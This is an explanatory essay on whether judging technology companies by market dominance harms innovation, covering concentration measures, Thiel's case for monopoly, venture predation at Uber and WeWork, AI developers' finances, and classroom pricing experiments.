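# Market dominance as a measure of success in technology companies, and its effect on innovation and AI development

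## The argument and the terms it uses

A company's success measure is the quantity that the people who run or fund it use to judge how well it is doing. Profit is the textbook choice, but investors, boards and founders in the technology industry often also look at position, meaning the company's market share, its control of scarce resources such as advanced chips, and the rivals it has beaten. Economists, regulators and technologists disagree about how judging companies by position affects innovation. The question matters more now that a small number of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

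The venture capitalist Michael Dempsey gives the critical view in an essay on his own industry. He writes that technology once had an ethos of progress and diffusion, meaning better tools for more people, but has since turned to "an obsession of sorts with power". He mostly objects that investors who used to favour individual choice now concentrate decisions among a select few. Dempsey concedes that the essay is somewhat idealistic and that he may be romanticising the past, so it is best read as an insider's testimony.

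Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, took the opposite view in October 2020, on the day the US Department of Justice sued the company over its search business. *Google says it isn't a dangerous monopoly* (Abril, 2020) quotes his post: "People use Google because they choose to, not because they're forced to." On this view, a company gains a large market share by serving customers well. A federal judge disagreed in Google's case, ruling in August 2024 that the company had broken US monopoly law (PPC Land, 2025). Still, Walker and Dempsey could both be right, because customers can freely choose a product and its owners can still end up with more power than anyone intended to give them.

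### A chain of four claims

The critics' case runs together several claims that need different evidence:

1. Investors, boards and founders treat dominance as success.
2. That reward changes what companies do.
3. The change slows research or misdirects it.
4. In AI, the result is concentrated power and less broad benefit.

Valuations, bonus contracts and founders' letters to shareholders can show whether people treat dominance as success. One clear sign that they do would be a competitor-oriented objective, which is a goal that a company states relative to its rivals rather than in terms of its own results, such as a market-share target. The claim that people treat dominance as success would look weak if investors valued market share only as a predictor of later profit and lost interest whenever that profit failed to arrive.

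Experiments and comparisons between similar companies can test whether the reward changes behaviour. If managers whose boards judge them against rivals give up profit to hurt those rivals, and managers whose boards judge them on profit do not, the effect the critics claim exists. If both groups behave alike, customers, the law or the managers' own habits were already determining their choices.

The claim about research can refer to how much research companies do or to the direction of innovation, meaning which technologies they work on. A company can double its research budget and still neglect the work that would help people most, because much of the benefit may be an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. The critics would be supported by evidence that companies cut research, or redirect it to defending their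 position, once they dominate, and contradicted by evidence that the prospect of dominance attracts funding for projects that would otherwise get none.

The claim about AI concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Proving it requires showing that these companies' leads last, that a few people come to control decisions affecting many others, and that broad benefit suffers. Broad benefit means gains that reach most people, after counting harms and risks as well as income and useful products. Rivals that catch up quickly would weaken the claim, and so would open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

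If one link in the argument fails, the others can still hold. Suppose investors care only about profit. Dominant companies might still do less research than challengers, and AI might still concentrate power because training costs so much. But the success measure would not explain these outcomes, so changing it could not be expected to change them. Similarly, a critic who loses the argument about research can still make the one about power.

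### From market share to concentration of power

Much of the dispute comes from using similar-sounding terms interchangeably. Market share is one firm's part of all sales or use in a market, and it depends on how the market is defined. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, who told Congress in July 2020 that Amazon had under 1% of a $25 trillion global retail market. Amazon's share of US online shopping is much larger.

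The definition of the market also decided a major lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, accused Meta of monopolising "personal social networking", a market it limited to Meta's Facebook and Instagram, Snapchat, and a minor app called MeWe. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube belonged in that market too. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) sets out his evidence, which included what people did during outages. When TikTok briefly went offline, they spent most of the freed time on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The opinion's exact figures are redacted, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell infers that Meta's share of the wider market was under 33%, too little for a monopoly. The FTC has asked an appeals court to reverse the decision, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*,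 arguing among other things that it had to prove a monopoly only as of the date it sued.

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost, or quality below what rivals would force, without losing most customers. The clause about quality matters for products that cost users nothing. Where there is a price, economists look at the markup, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit (the marginal cost). Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, give the simplest pricing rule for a company that maximises profit:

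P = MC × ε / (ε − 1)

Here P is the price, MC is the marginal cost and ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales the company loses when it raises its price by 1%. If ε is 5, the most profitable price is 1.25 times marginal cost. If customers have fewer alternatives and ε is 2, the most profitable price is twice marginal cost.

Market share is not part of this rule. A company with 90% of a market has little power if a newcomer could take its customers next month. The International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024) explains that competition authorities therefore treat share as indirect evidence of power and examine barriers to entry separately. A markup over marginal cost is not always a sign of a problem either. Software costs a lot to develop and very little to copy, so a company that priced at marginal cost would never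 recover its research spending.

Market power does not imply market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. A city may have hundreds of restaurants, none with even 2% of the trade, and each may have regulars who would pay higher prices. Judge Boasberg made a related point in the Meta case, that almost every company has some market power but it usually falls well short of monopoly. Everyday usage adds to the confusion. The investor Peter Thiel praises monopoly, but according to the Mises Institute's *Peter Thiel on Monopoly and Competition*, he means a large share that a company wins by out-competing its rivals.

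The standard gauge of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, as the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) sets out, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results. The index approaches zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

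If the two smallest firms merge and keep their customers, the market has shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent:

40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400

A merger of firms with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which the FTC's chairman kept in force in a February 2025 memo (Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*), a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The authorities presume that a merger in such a market is illegal if it adds more than 100 points, though the companies may rebut the presumption. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* has a second test, for merged firms with more than 30% of the market, which doesn't apply here because the merged firm would have exactly 30%. The index would rise by the same 400 points even if the merger combined two weak firms into one that might compete better with the leader.

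Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, works through two standard models that give opposite answers about whether market power rises with concentration. In the Cournot model, companies sell identical goods and compete by choosing how much to produce, and more concentration goes with more market power. The average margin, as a fraction of price, equals the HHI (with shares written as fractions) divided by the elasticity of demand for the whole market. With an elasticity of 2, an HHI of 0.30 means an average margin of 15%, and an HHI of 0.34 means 17%.

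The other model, a simplified version of one by Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano, has companies with different costs selling products that are only partly interchangeable. If buyers become more willing to switch, perhaps because comparing products gets easier, the companies with the highest costs go out of business and the most efficient ones pick up their customers. Concentration rises while the average margin falls. The survivors' average profit still rises because they sell so much more. Syverson concludes that concentration is worse than a noisy measure of market power, since in general nobody knows whether a rise in concentration indicates more market power or less.

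Defenders of large companies have relied on this reasoning for half a century. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that successful companies grow because they are better, and that their growth concentrates the market. He found that large firms in concentrated industries had lower costs than their smaller rivals, while large firms elsewhere had no such advantage. In 1977 Sam Peltzman found that concentration was associated with higher prices, but much more strongly with lower costs. The Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, credits the two men with overturning the older presumption against concentrated industries.

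Shapiro and Yurukoglu reach a similar view of recent US data. They point out that if regional retailers expand across the country, national concentration rises even as shoppers in each town gain more choice. A critical reply in The Sling argues that courts have already found monopolies in search and advertising technology, so establishing them doesn't require an economy-wide study. This is a fair point, and it is consistent with Shapiro and Yurukoglu's view that evidence about a particular market can settle questions that an index cannot.

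A market can be concentrated without network effects. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a messaging app does when a user's friends join. Markets also become concentrated through mergers, better products or economies of scale, where the cost of each unit falls as output grows. Network effects do not always leave one winner, because people can use several services at once. Judge Boasberg found that most customers of each large social app also used the others. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, finds both network effects and economies of scale at every level of the AI industry, from data to models. She proposes replacing the single index with a dashboard that also tracks entry, innovation, changes in rank among companies, ease of switching and access to strategic inputs.

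Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations control economic, political or military decisions that affect many. Network effects alone do not cause this. An online chess site may attract nearly every player in the world without giving its owners any significant power outside chess. Five AI companies of equal size would compete hard and might keep prices close to cost, but five chief executives would still make choices that affected billions of people. Shapiro and Yurukoglu deliberately leave political power out of their study because it requires different evidence to measure and different policies to control, such as rules on lobbying and media ownership. Their finding that competition has not broadly declined therefore does not answer Dempsey's argument, which is about who makes the decisions.

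### Value created and value captured

The value a product creates is its total benefit to everyone minus the cost of providing it. The company captures only the part it keeps as profit. Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify, can create far more value than its makers capture. The Decoder reports a study that put the cost of rewriting all widely used open-source packages at $4.15 billion if they were rewritten once, and at $8.8 trillion if every company that uses them had to write its own. The larger figure overstates the benefit, since many companies would do without the software before paying that much, but even a small fraction of it is far more than programmers earn from code they give away. Free software would therefore have almost no market share measured by revenue.

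Investors earn their return from captured value, so a measure of success that suits them can miss most of what a technology does for other people. Both sides of the dispute can use this gap in their arguments. Defenders can say that even very profitable innovators leave most of the benefit to customers, while critics can say that products with large benefits but little value to capture will struggle to find funding.

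A large total benefit may also go mostly to a minority of users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues used online choice experiments to estimate how much US adults would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, which implies a benefit to US users of about $172 billion a year, but the median was $11.40. Most of the total therefore comes from a minority who value chatbots very highly, so a measure of success aimed at broad benefit would have to include the median as well as the total.

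### Why a good measure can go bad

Market share is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for how well a company serves people. A proxy becomes less reliable when people make it a target, a principle known as Goodhart's law. It generalizes a 1975 observation about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it as a means of control.

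Suppose a team has ten months to divide between improving its product and negotiating deals that make the product the preset option on new phones. Each month of product work adds one point of market share and makes users better off, while a month of negotiating adds two points and does nothing for users. As long as nobody pays the team for share, it works on the product, and so do its competitors. Shares across the industry then reflect quality, and an investor who studies the record will correctly notice that the biggest companies have the best products. If the investor then starts paying for share, the team works only on deals and gains 20 points instead of 10 without improving the product, so the pattern the investor noticed no longer holds.

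How badly a proxy fails depends on how easy its shortcuts are to take. If users can and readily do change a preset option with one tap, deals to be that option add no market share, and the team goes back to improving the product. This is roughly Google's position. After a court limited how the company distributes its services in September 2025, *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search* (Mulholland, 2025) repeated that "people can easily choose the services they want". Profit is also a proxy, and a manager can raise it by using market power as well as by improving the product. A critic of market share as a measure of success therefore has to show that its shortcuts are easier or more damaging than those of whatever measure would replace it.

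## How investors reward market dominance

Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook. He taught his theory of startups at Stanford University in 2012 and published it in 2014 as the book *Zero to One*. The book gives advice to founders, but it also describes the kind of company he wants to fund as a venture capitalist, an investor who buys stakes in young companies in the hope of selling them for much more.

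### Thiel's case for monopoly

Thiel starts from the premise that competition removes profit. Under the pricing rule given earlier, if customers have so many alternatives that the elasticity of demand is 50, the most profitable price is only about 2% above marginal cost, and that 2% has to cover research, offices and all other fixed costs. A company in that position has to think about surviving the year, while one without close rivals keeps more of what its customers pay and can make plans that take a decade.

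He also thinks that competition narrows people's ideas. In an interview with the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, he argues that people who compete watch those around them and copy what others already value, so they lose sight of building anything new. He concludes that monopoly is always good for a founder.

He accepts that, for society, monopolies "deserve their bad reputation when things are static", because the owner then merely collects a toll. But he defends what his book calls a creative monopoly, a company that has no competitors because it offers something unique. His example is Apple's first smartphone, which created no artificial scarcity because nothing comparable had been on sale. A company can instead dominate by keeping rivals from reaching customers, for instance by buying those rivals, signing exclusive contracts or selling below cost until competitors close.

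The same company can do both at different times. Thiel's example of a breakthrough is PageRank, the algorithm that made Google's search results better than anyone else's, but a judge later found that Google had broken monopoly law. An investor who held Google shares throughout made money in both periods. Thiel's distinction matters a great deal to the public, but neither his advice to founders nor an investor's return depends on it.

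He argues that monopoly profit pays for research. MIT Technology Review's *The Contrarian's Guide to Changing the World* (2014), a review of the book, quotes his line that the promise of lasting monopoly profits "provides a powerful incentive to innovate". Google's search profits, for example, paid for its work on cloud computing, mobile devices and robotics. The reviewer finds the point worth debating and gives evidence on each side. AT&T, the US telephone monopoly for most of the twentieth century, produced the transistor, while Microsoft used its market share to limit customers' choices without inventing anything of similar importance.

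The reviewer mainly criticizes Thiel's account of where technology comes from. Thiel doesn't discuss who pays for basic science, although Silicon Valley's companies depend on it. A 1994 grant from the US National Science Foundation supported the work that led two Stanford students to found Google, and Tesla took a $465 million government loan in its early days. Thiel also overlooks progress in small steps, such as the steady fall in the cost of solar power, which venture capitalists avoid because no single step pays enough. These points don't refute the claim that monopolists can afford research, but public money funded the early ideas behind Google's search engine before there was a company to earn monopoly profits from them.

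### Why a venture fund needs a very large winner

Thiel's taste for monopoly fits the arithmetic of venture capital. Suppose a fund has $100 million, puts $5 million into each of 20 startups, and wants to return three times its money. Most startups fail, so a plausible set of results looks like this:

| Result | Startups | Money in ($m) | Money back ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | 15 | 75 | 0 |
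| Return double | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| The winner | 1 | 5 | 260 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 300 |

For the fund to reach $300 million, the last startup has to return $260 million, or 52 times the fund's stake. Investors say such returns follow a power law, meaning that a few investments bring in most of the money. Thiel told Knowledge at Wharton that the outcomes are so unequal that the hundredth employee at Google did better than the founders who run most venture-backed startups.

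Suppose the fund owns 10% of the winner when it sells. The company then has to be worth $2.6 billion. Buyers might pay five times annual sales for a company that can keep its prices well above cost, but only one times annual sales for a company with thin margins and many rivals. The dominant company would need annual sales of $520 million to reach the target. The competitive one would need five times as much, $2.6 billion, which it could get from a modest share of an enormous market.

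The arithmetic also affects how much risk the fund wants its startups to take. For example, each startup might have a choice between two plans. A cautious plan has an 80% chance of tripling the investors' money, while a bold plan, such as trying to take over a national market, has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the money. Either plan loses all the money if it fails. Assuming the startups' results are independent, if all 20 are cautious, the fund has about a 1% chance of reaching $300 million, because every startup must succeed. If all 20 are bold, one success is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For the founder of any one startup, however, the bold plan cuts the chance of success from 80% to 5%.

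*Venture Predation*, by the law professors Wansley and Weinstein (2023), describes how investors deal with this conflict. Venture capitalists usually sit on the boards of the companies they fund and use that power to encourage extreme risks. They also increasingly let founders sell some of their shares to private investors before the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange. A founder who already has several million dollars is more willing to risk the rest.

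Venture funds are also under time pressure because they typically last ten years. Choosing startups and later selling them takes up part of that time, leaving each company only five or six years to grow. To return 52 times the investment in six years, a stake has to grow by about 93% a year. Few products spread that fast on their merits alone, so investors look for companies that can grow faster by spending more money.

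Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, named this approach blitzscaling. It means sacrificing efficiency to grow as fast as possible, even while it is unclear whether the business will ever work. The best argument for it is network effects. A platform that connects two groups, such as drivers and passengers, is useless to each group until the other has joined, so somebody has to pay the first users to join. Once the platform is large, newcomers join without a subsidy and rivals struggle to catch up.

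Investors have often paid for size long before a company made any profit. Wansley and Weinstein note that Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion when it had no revenue, because Facebook saw the app's growth as a threat. The music service Spotify was worth $26.5 billion at the end of its first day on the stock market in 2018, when it had 71 million subscribers and had never made a profit. More than three-quarters of the companies that went public in 2017 had lost money over the previous twelve months. These buyers treated market position as success, though presumably most of them expected profit to follow.

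### Venture predation

Blitzscaling can turn into predatory pricing, which competition law forbids. A company engaged in predatory pricing sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices above the competitive level to recoup its losses. From the 1950s onward, economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that this rarely makes sense. John McGee pointed out in 1958 that a company with 75% of sales loses three times as much in a price war as all its rivals together, if their costs are the same. The rivals can also close temporarily and return when prices rise.

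The US Supreme Court largely accepted this view. Since a 1993 case, *Brooke Group*, anyone who sues over predatory pricing has had to prove that the accused company priced below cost and also had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses. Plaintiffs have almost never managed it. Later economists showed that predation can be rational when rivals and their lenders cannot see the predator's true costs, because they may wrongly conclude that it has become more efficient and give up. Wansley and Weinstein accept that argument and add that venture capital removes the need to recoup at all. Their strategy of venture predation has three steps:

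1. Venture capitalists give a startup a large reserve of cash.
2. The startup uses the cash to sell below cost, drives out or tames its rivals, and takes a dominant share of the market.
3. The venture capitalists, and often the founders, sell their shares to investors who believe that the company can recoup its losses later.

Private companies have an advantage when they sell at a loss to gain market dominance, because they do not have to publish their accounts. Their founders and investors can agree in a confidential board meeting to keep losing money, while rivals and their banks can only guess whether the low prices reflect low costs.

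Early investors can profit even if the company never becomes a monopoly. Suppose a startup has spent $1 billion on subsidies and leads its market. Later investors think it has a 20% chance of becoming a monopoly worth $10 billion and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, so a fair price for the whole company is $2 billion. An early investor who paid $5 million for a stake that is now 10% sells it for $200 million, 40 times the original cost. If the company then fails, the later investors bear the loss, though they were not necessarily foolish to buy, since the price allowed for the risk. But the sale depends on their believing in the 20% chance, so the strategy cannot work indefinitely if dominance never leads to profit and buyers learn from experience.

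### What happened at Uber

The professors' main case is Uber. It began as a website for ordering expensive black cars and later added a mobile app. After its competitors Sidecar and Lyft let drivers use their own vehicles, Uber copied them and began raising unprecedented sums, a total of about $24 billion before it went public. It spent much of this on subsidizing fares and on driver bonuses. A 2014 advertisement promised rides at half the price of a taxi.

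Some subsidy made sense, because Uber needed drivers to attract passengers and passengers to attract drivers. Wansley and Weinstein argue that Uber kept subsidising long after it had enough of both. Its network effects were weak, since drivers and passengers could easily use Lyft's app as well. Uber's annual operating loss rose from $644 million in 2014 to a peak of $4.1 billion in 2017, and its losses over the five years to 2018 totalled about $12 billion. In return, it held over 90% of the US ride-hailing market by early 2015. Scandals later sent some customers to Lyft, and the market settled into a duopoly in which Uber has about three-quarters of the business.

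Investors' returns on Uber depended on when they bought. The venture firm Benchmark invested $9 million in 2011 and ended with about $5.8 billion, more than 600 times its investment. Menlo Ventures, which invested $20 million in the next round, sold half its shares early for 93 times what they had cost. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder who ran Uber until 2017, sold $1.4 billion of shares before the company went public. Investors who bought at the public offering in May 2019 did worse. Uber's bankers had talked of a $120 billion valuation, but the company listed at $82.4 billion and ended its first day at $69.7 billion.

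Uber's executives had told those investors to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25% once competition eased. The company did not report an operating profit until the second quarter of 2023, and the professors doubted that it would last. But Uber reported an operating profit for all of 2023 and has been profitable since. Its later investors were therefore not left with a worthless company, though it is unclear from the profits alone whether Uber is recouping the cost of predation or running a large network more efficiently.

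The office-rental company WeWork opened next to smaller competitors and undercut them. When the founder of one competitor, NextSpace, tried to raise money to fight back, venture capitalists asked why they should back him instead of WeWork. Bankers suggested that WeWork might be worth as much as $104 billion. But when it published its accounts before a planned listing, investors saw that it had lost $1.69 billion in 2018, and the offering collapsed. The Japanese investor SoftBank lost most of the more than $20 billion it had invested in or lent to WeWork. Benchmark, which had again invested early, had already sold shares for $315.5 million, about 15 times what it had paid.

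Bird, which rented out electric scooters, failed because its competitors had venture money too. It reached a $1 billion valuation faster than any company before it and spread to 120 cities in fourteen months, but its rival Lime was just as willing to lose money. By its own accounts, Bird made a net loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Its founder sold $44 million of his shares within a year of putting the first scooters on the street.

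### Objections to the theory

One of three objections Wansley and Weinstein consider is that their theory depends on foolish buyers, since rational late-stage investors would have learned from Uber and WeWork not to buy shares in loss-making companies. They reply that this is hindsight, because Uber might have kept over 90% of its market if its leaders had avoided scandal, and that a small chance of becoming the next Google can justify a high price. Their reply is persuasive for any single purchase but less so for a whole industry, and they allow that the late 2010s were unusual, with low interest rates and more money available than good startups to invest in. They also accept that published accounts make the strategy harder, as happened at WeWork.

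Another objection is that startups price below cost for innocent reasons, such as getting a platform started or testing a new product. The professors agree that many do, but say that predators aim their price cuts at particular rivals and keep them up for years. Uber, for instance, created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying nearby drivers, so that it could offer them more. Aiming at a rival is weak evidence of predation, because ordinary competitors also try to win each other's customers and staff. The length of the subsidies is better evidence, since Uber's fares began to rise noticeably only in 2018.

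Even so, not all of Uber's growth came from subsidies. Most cities fixed taxi fares, and some limited the number of taxis, so an app that let people order a car from their phones would have taken some business from taxis at any reasonable price. Nobody knows what Uber's share would have been if its fares had covered the full cost of its rides.

The professors concede that the strategy doesn't require venture capital. A private equity firm or an eccentric billionaire could also fund predation and sell their stake before the company recoups its losses. The professors expect this to happen less often because few other investors are as used to large losses, and as closely involved in management, as venture capitalists. The concession matters for AI because much of the money there comes from large technology companies.

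Their most serious charge is waste. A startup that tries to develop a technology and fails may still leave behind patents, published research and skilled staff, whereas money spent on cheap rides leaves very little. They believe some useful startups went unfunded as a result, which is plausible, but they do not identify any.

### Does AI repeat the pattern?

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly thinks AI is going the same way. His *AI Has an Uber Problem* (2024) compares Silicon Valley to a planned economy. In a healthy market, he argues, many startups would try different products, prices and business models for years, and customers would decide which survived. When a few investors hold most of the money, founders compete for funding instead, and the best-funded company can buy up the customers before startups have tried the alternatives. He points out that Sidecar, which came up with ride-hailing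 in private cars, fell behind because it could not raise enough money. Google, by contrast, had needed only $36 million of venture capital on its way to dominating search.

O'Reilly makes an exception for companies that spend capital on creating something new. Tesla and SpaceX spent theirs on research, factories, cars and rockets, which he calls the proper use of capital. He accepts that training large AI models is also expensive. But he worries that investors who put in billions expect a hundredfold return, and that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to satisfy them only by "crushing all competition". He adds that partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google leave the choice of winners to even fewer people.

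When he wrote this, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published its accounts. Anthropic began to do so in October 2026, when it filed for a share offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss as the notes became more valuable. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million, and the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

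Anthropic then added its third-quarter results, which showed revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed the roughly $5 billion it spent on computing power rented at short notice (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

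The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used a net total of about $10 billion, less than Uber's operating losses over five years, to build a business with far higher sales than Uber's. The comparison will become less favorable to Anthropic if demand is lower than expected, because the company has promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing.

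OpenAI's losses are much larger. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI therefore lost roughly $13.50 for every $10 of revenue, a worse ratio than Bird's. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027.

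### Where the Uber comparison fails

A large loss can come from selling below cost or from heavy spending on research, and the two have very different consequences. If a company charges $10 for a ride that costs $12 to provide, it loses $2 per ride, and doubling the number of rides doubles the loss. It can become profitable only by cutting the cost of a ride or raising the price, and raising the price is easier if its rivals have gone.

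Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion on training a model and earns $10 billion from customers, whose requests cost $4 billion in computing to answer. It loses $4 billion that year. But training costs the same however many people use the model. If sales double at the same price, the developer takes in $20 billion, spends $8 billion on answering requests and $10 billion on training, and makes a profit of $2 billion, even if its rivals are still in business. By O'Reilly's own test, training therefore counts as the same kind of spending as Tesla's factories, not Uber's cheap fares.

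The comparison with Uber still partly holds, for two reasons. First, AI developers have to keep spending on training, because one that stops improving its models soon loses customers to those that continue. If each new model costs twice as much as the last, sales have to double each time just to keep up. Second, OpenAI lets most people use ChatGPT for free, and each free user adds to its losses, as each cheap ride added to Uber's, unless advertising covers the cost. Huxiu puts OpenAI's advertising revenue at $3 billion a year, about 6% of its total revenue. OpenAI's overall operating loss does not show how much comes from subsidised use and how much from research. Accounts as detailed as Anthropic's would help to separate the two, and OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

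AI prices have been falling, as Uber's fares did at first. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the charitable charges, was still 15%, down from 19%. This suggests that customers were covering most of its costs, including training, and that the cuts reflected competition rather than venture predation, in which a company sells far below cost.

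### What the valuations assume

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion at $83 a share in the largest share offering on record. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at the end of the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion. O'Reilly claimed that prices like this make sense only if competition disappears.

If investors want annual profit to reach one twenty-fifth of that value, Anthropic has to earn $70 billion a year, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. With a profit margin of 35%, it would need sales of $200 billion a year. If the world comes to spend $2 trillion a year on AI services, this is a tenth of the market, and several competitors could do equally well. If the world spends only $300 billion, Anthropic needs two-thirds of it. A buyer at this price is therefore betting on a very large market or on dominance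 of a smaller one, and the price alone is not enough to tell which. Anthropic may not be able to keep a 35% margin if it has strong rivals, and at 15% it would need sales of $467 billion a year.

The offering also differs from the last step of venture predation, in which early investors sell their shares. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million, worth about $2 billion. Publishing accounts had scared buyers away from WeWork, but Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had planned. The buyers received a claim on future profits but little control, because a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).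 This is only early evidence about who will profit. Existing shareholders usually have to wait about 180 days after a listing before they can sell freely, so any large sales by early investors would come in 2027.

Events since 2024 only partly support O'Reilly's broader claim that capital picks the winners. OpenAI had the best-known product and enormous funding, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue, and investors then favoured Anthropic. Huxiu reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. Customers' choices clearly outweighed investors' earlier preferences, but those customers were choosing between companies that already had billions of dollars in funding. Nolan notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which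 compete with it. A small team with a different approach to AI might never have reached customers.

OpenAI's trouble with its funding round also gives some evidence of what investors reward. Its revenue had grown by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, and investors had tolerated its losses for years. By the end of November its annualised revenue, the latest sales projected over a full year, had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, around 20% below the company's plan. On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers, which few internet companies have ever reached, but Landymore describes investors as hesitant to put in more money. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. Investors seem to have valued its customer base as a sign of future profits and to have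 become doubtful when sales stopped rising. This is a weaker form of the critics' first claim, because it treats dominance as a means to profit. It still gives a company that needs new funding every year a strong reason to keep growing, even if it has to sell at a loss.

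## How managers behave when they are judged against rivals

Investors who want dominance affect a company only if they change its managers' decisions. A manager whose board asks for market share may give up profit to get ahead of a rival, or may still charge the most profitable price because costs and customers leave no better choice. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested which of these managers do, mostly with students and executives in classrooms.

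### The pricing experiments

Armstrong and Collopy ran the best-known tests, reported in *Competitor Orientation* (1996). Between 1986 and 1995 they asked 1,016 people, most of them MBA students with work experience, to act as marketing manager of an imaginary company called Big Guys. Each person read a five-year profit forecast and chose a low or a high price for a new product. The high price always earned Big Guys $80 million and the low price $40 million. Some subjects saw only those figures, while others also saw how each price would affect a rival, Other Guys. The last two columns give the share of subjects who chose the low, less profitable price.

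| Version | Rival's profit at low price | Rival's profit at high price | 5-year forecast | 20-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival information | not shown | not shown | 14% of 65 | 12% of 42 |
| Harm | −$100m | $40m | 34% of 139 | 45% of 40 |
| Beat | $20m | $160m | 60% of 60 | 30% of 40 |

In the harm version, Big Guys finishes ahead at either price, but its rival takes a heavy loss at the low price. In the beat version, the rival makes money at either price, and Big Guys finishes ahead only at the low price. Six economics and finance professors looked at both versions and agreed that the high price maximised profit.

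Subjects might have been giving up profit now to earn more once the rival had gone, so Armstrong and Collopy repeated the test with forecasts covering 20 years. People in the harm version chose the low price at least as often as before, but in the beat version the share who chose it halved, which the researchers could not explain. The remaining gap, 30% against 12%, is only just significant on a one-tailed test. The 60% figure is therefore less reliable than it looks, and long-term thinking may account for part of it.

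In another variation, subjects chose which of two managers to promote. Both had already run similar regions for five years, and subjects knew that all the rivals were still in business. In the harm version, 40% promoted the manager who had earned less, and in the beat version 51% did. Some may have thought that finishing ahead of a rival showed skill, which would be a reasonable ground for promotion and has little to do with spite.

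Business teaching seems to encourage people to give up profit to harm competitors. One group of subjects first read an article recommending the experience curve, the idea that a company should cut prices early because its unit costs fall as its total output grows. In that group, 59% chose the low price, which was the less profitable option, compared with 45% of a comparison group. A neutral description of the same idea made no difference in one test and a small difference in another. Students further into their management courses also chose the low price more often, with 55% of the most advanced choosing it compared with 38% of beginners. One subject, a former consultant, wrote that he or she would "definitely pay to harm my competitors".

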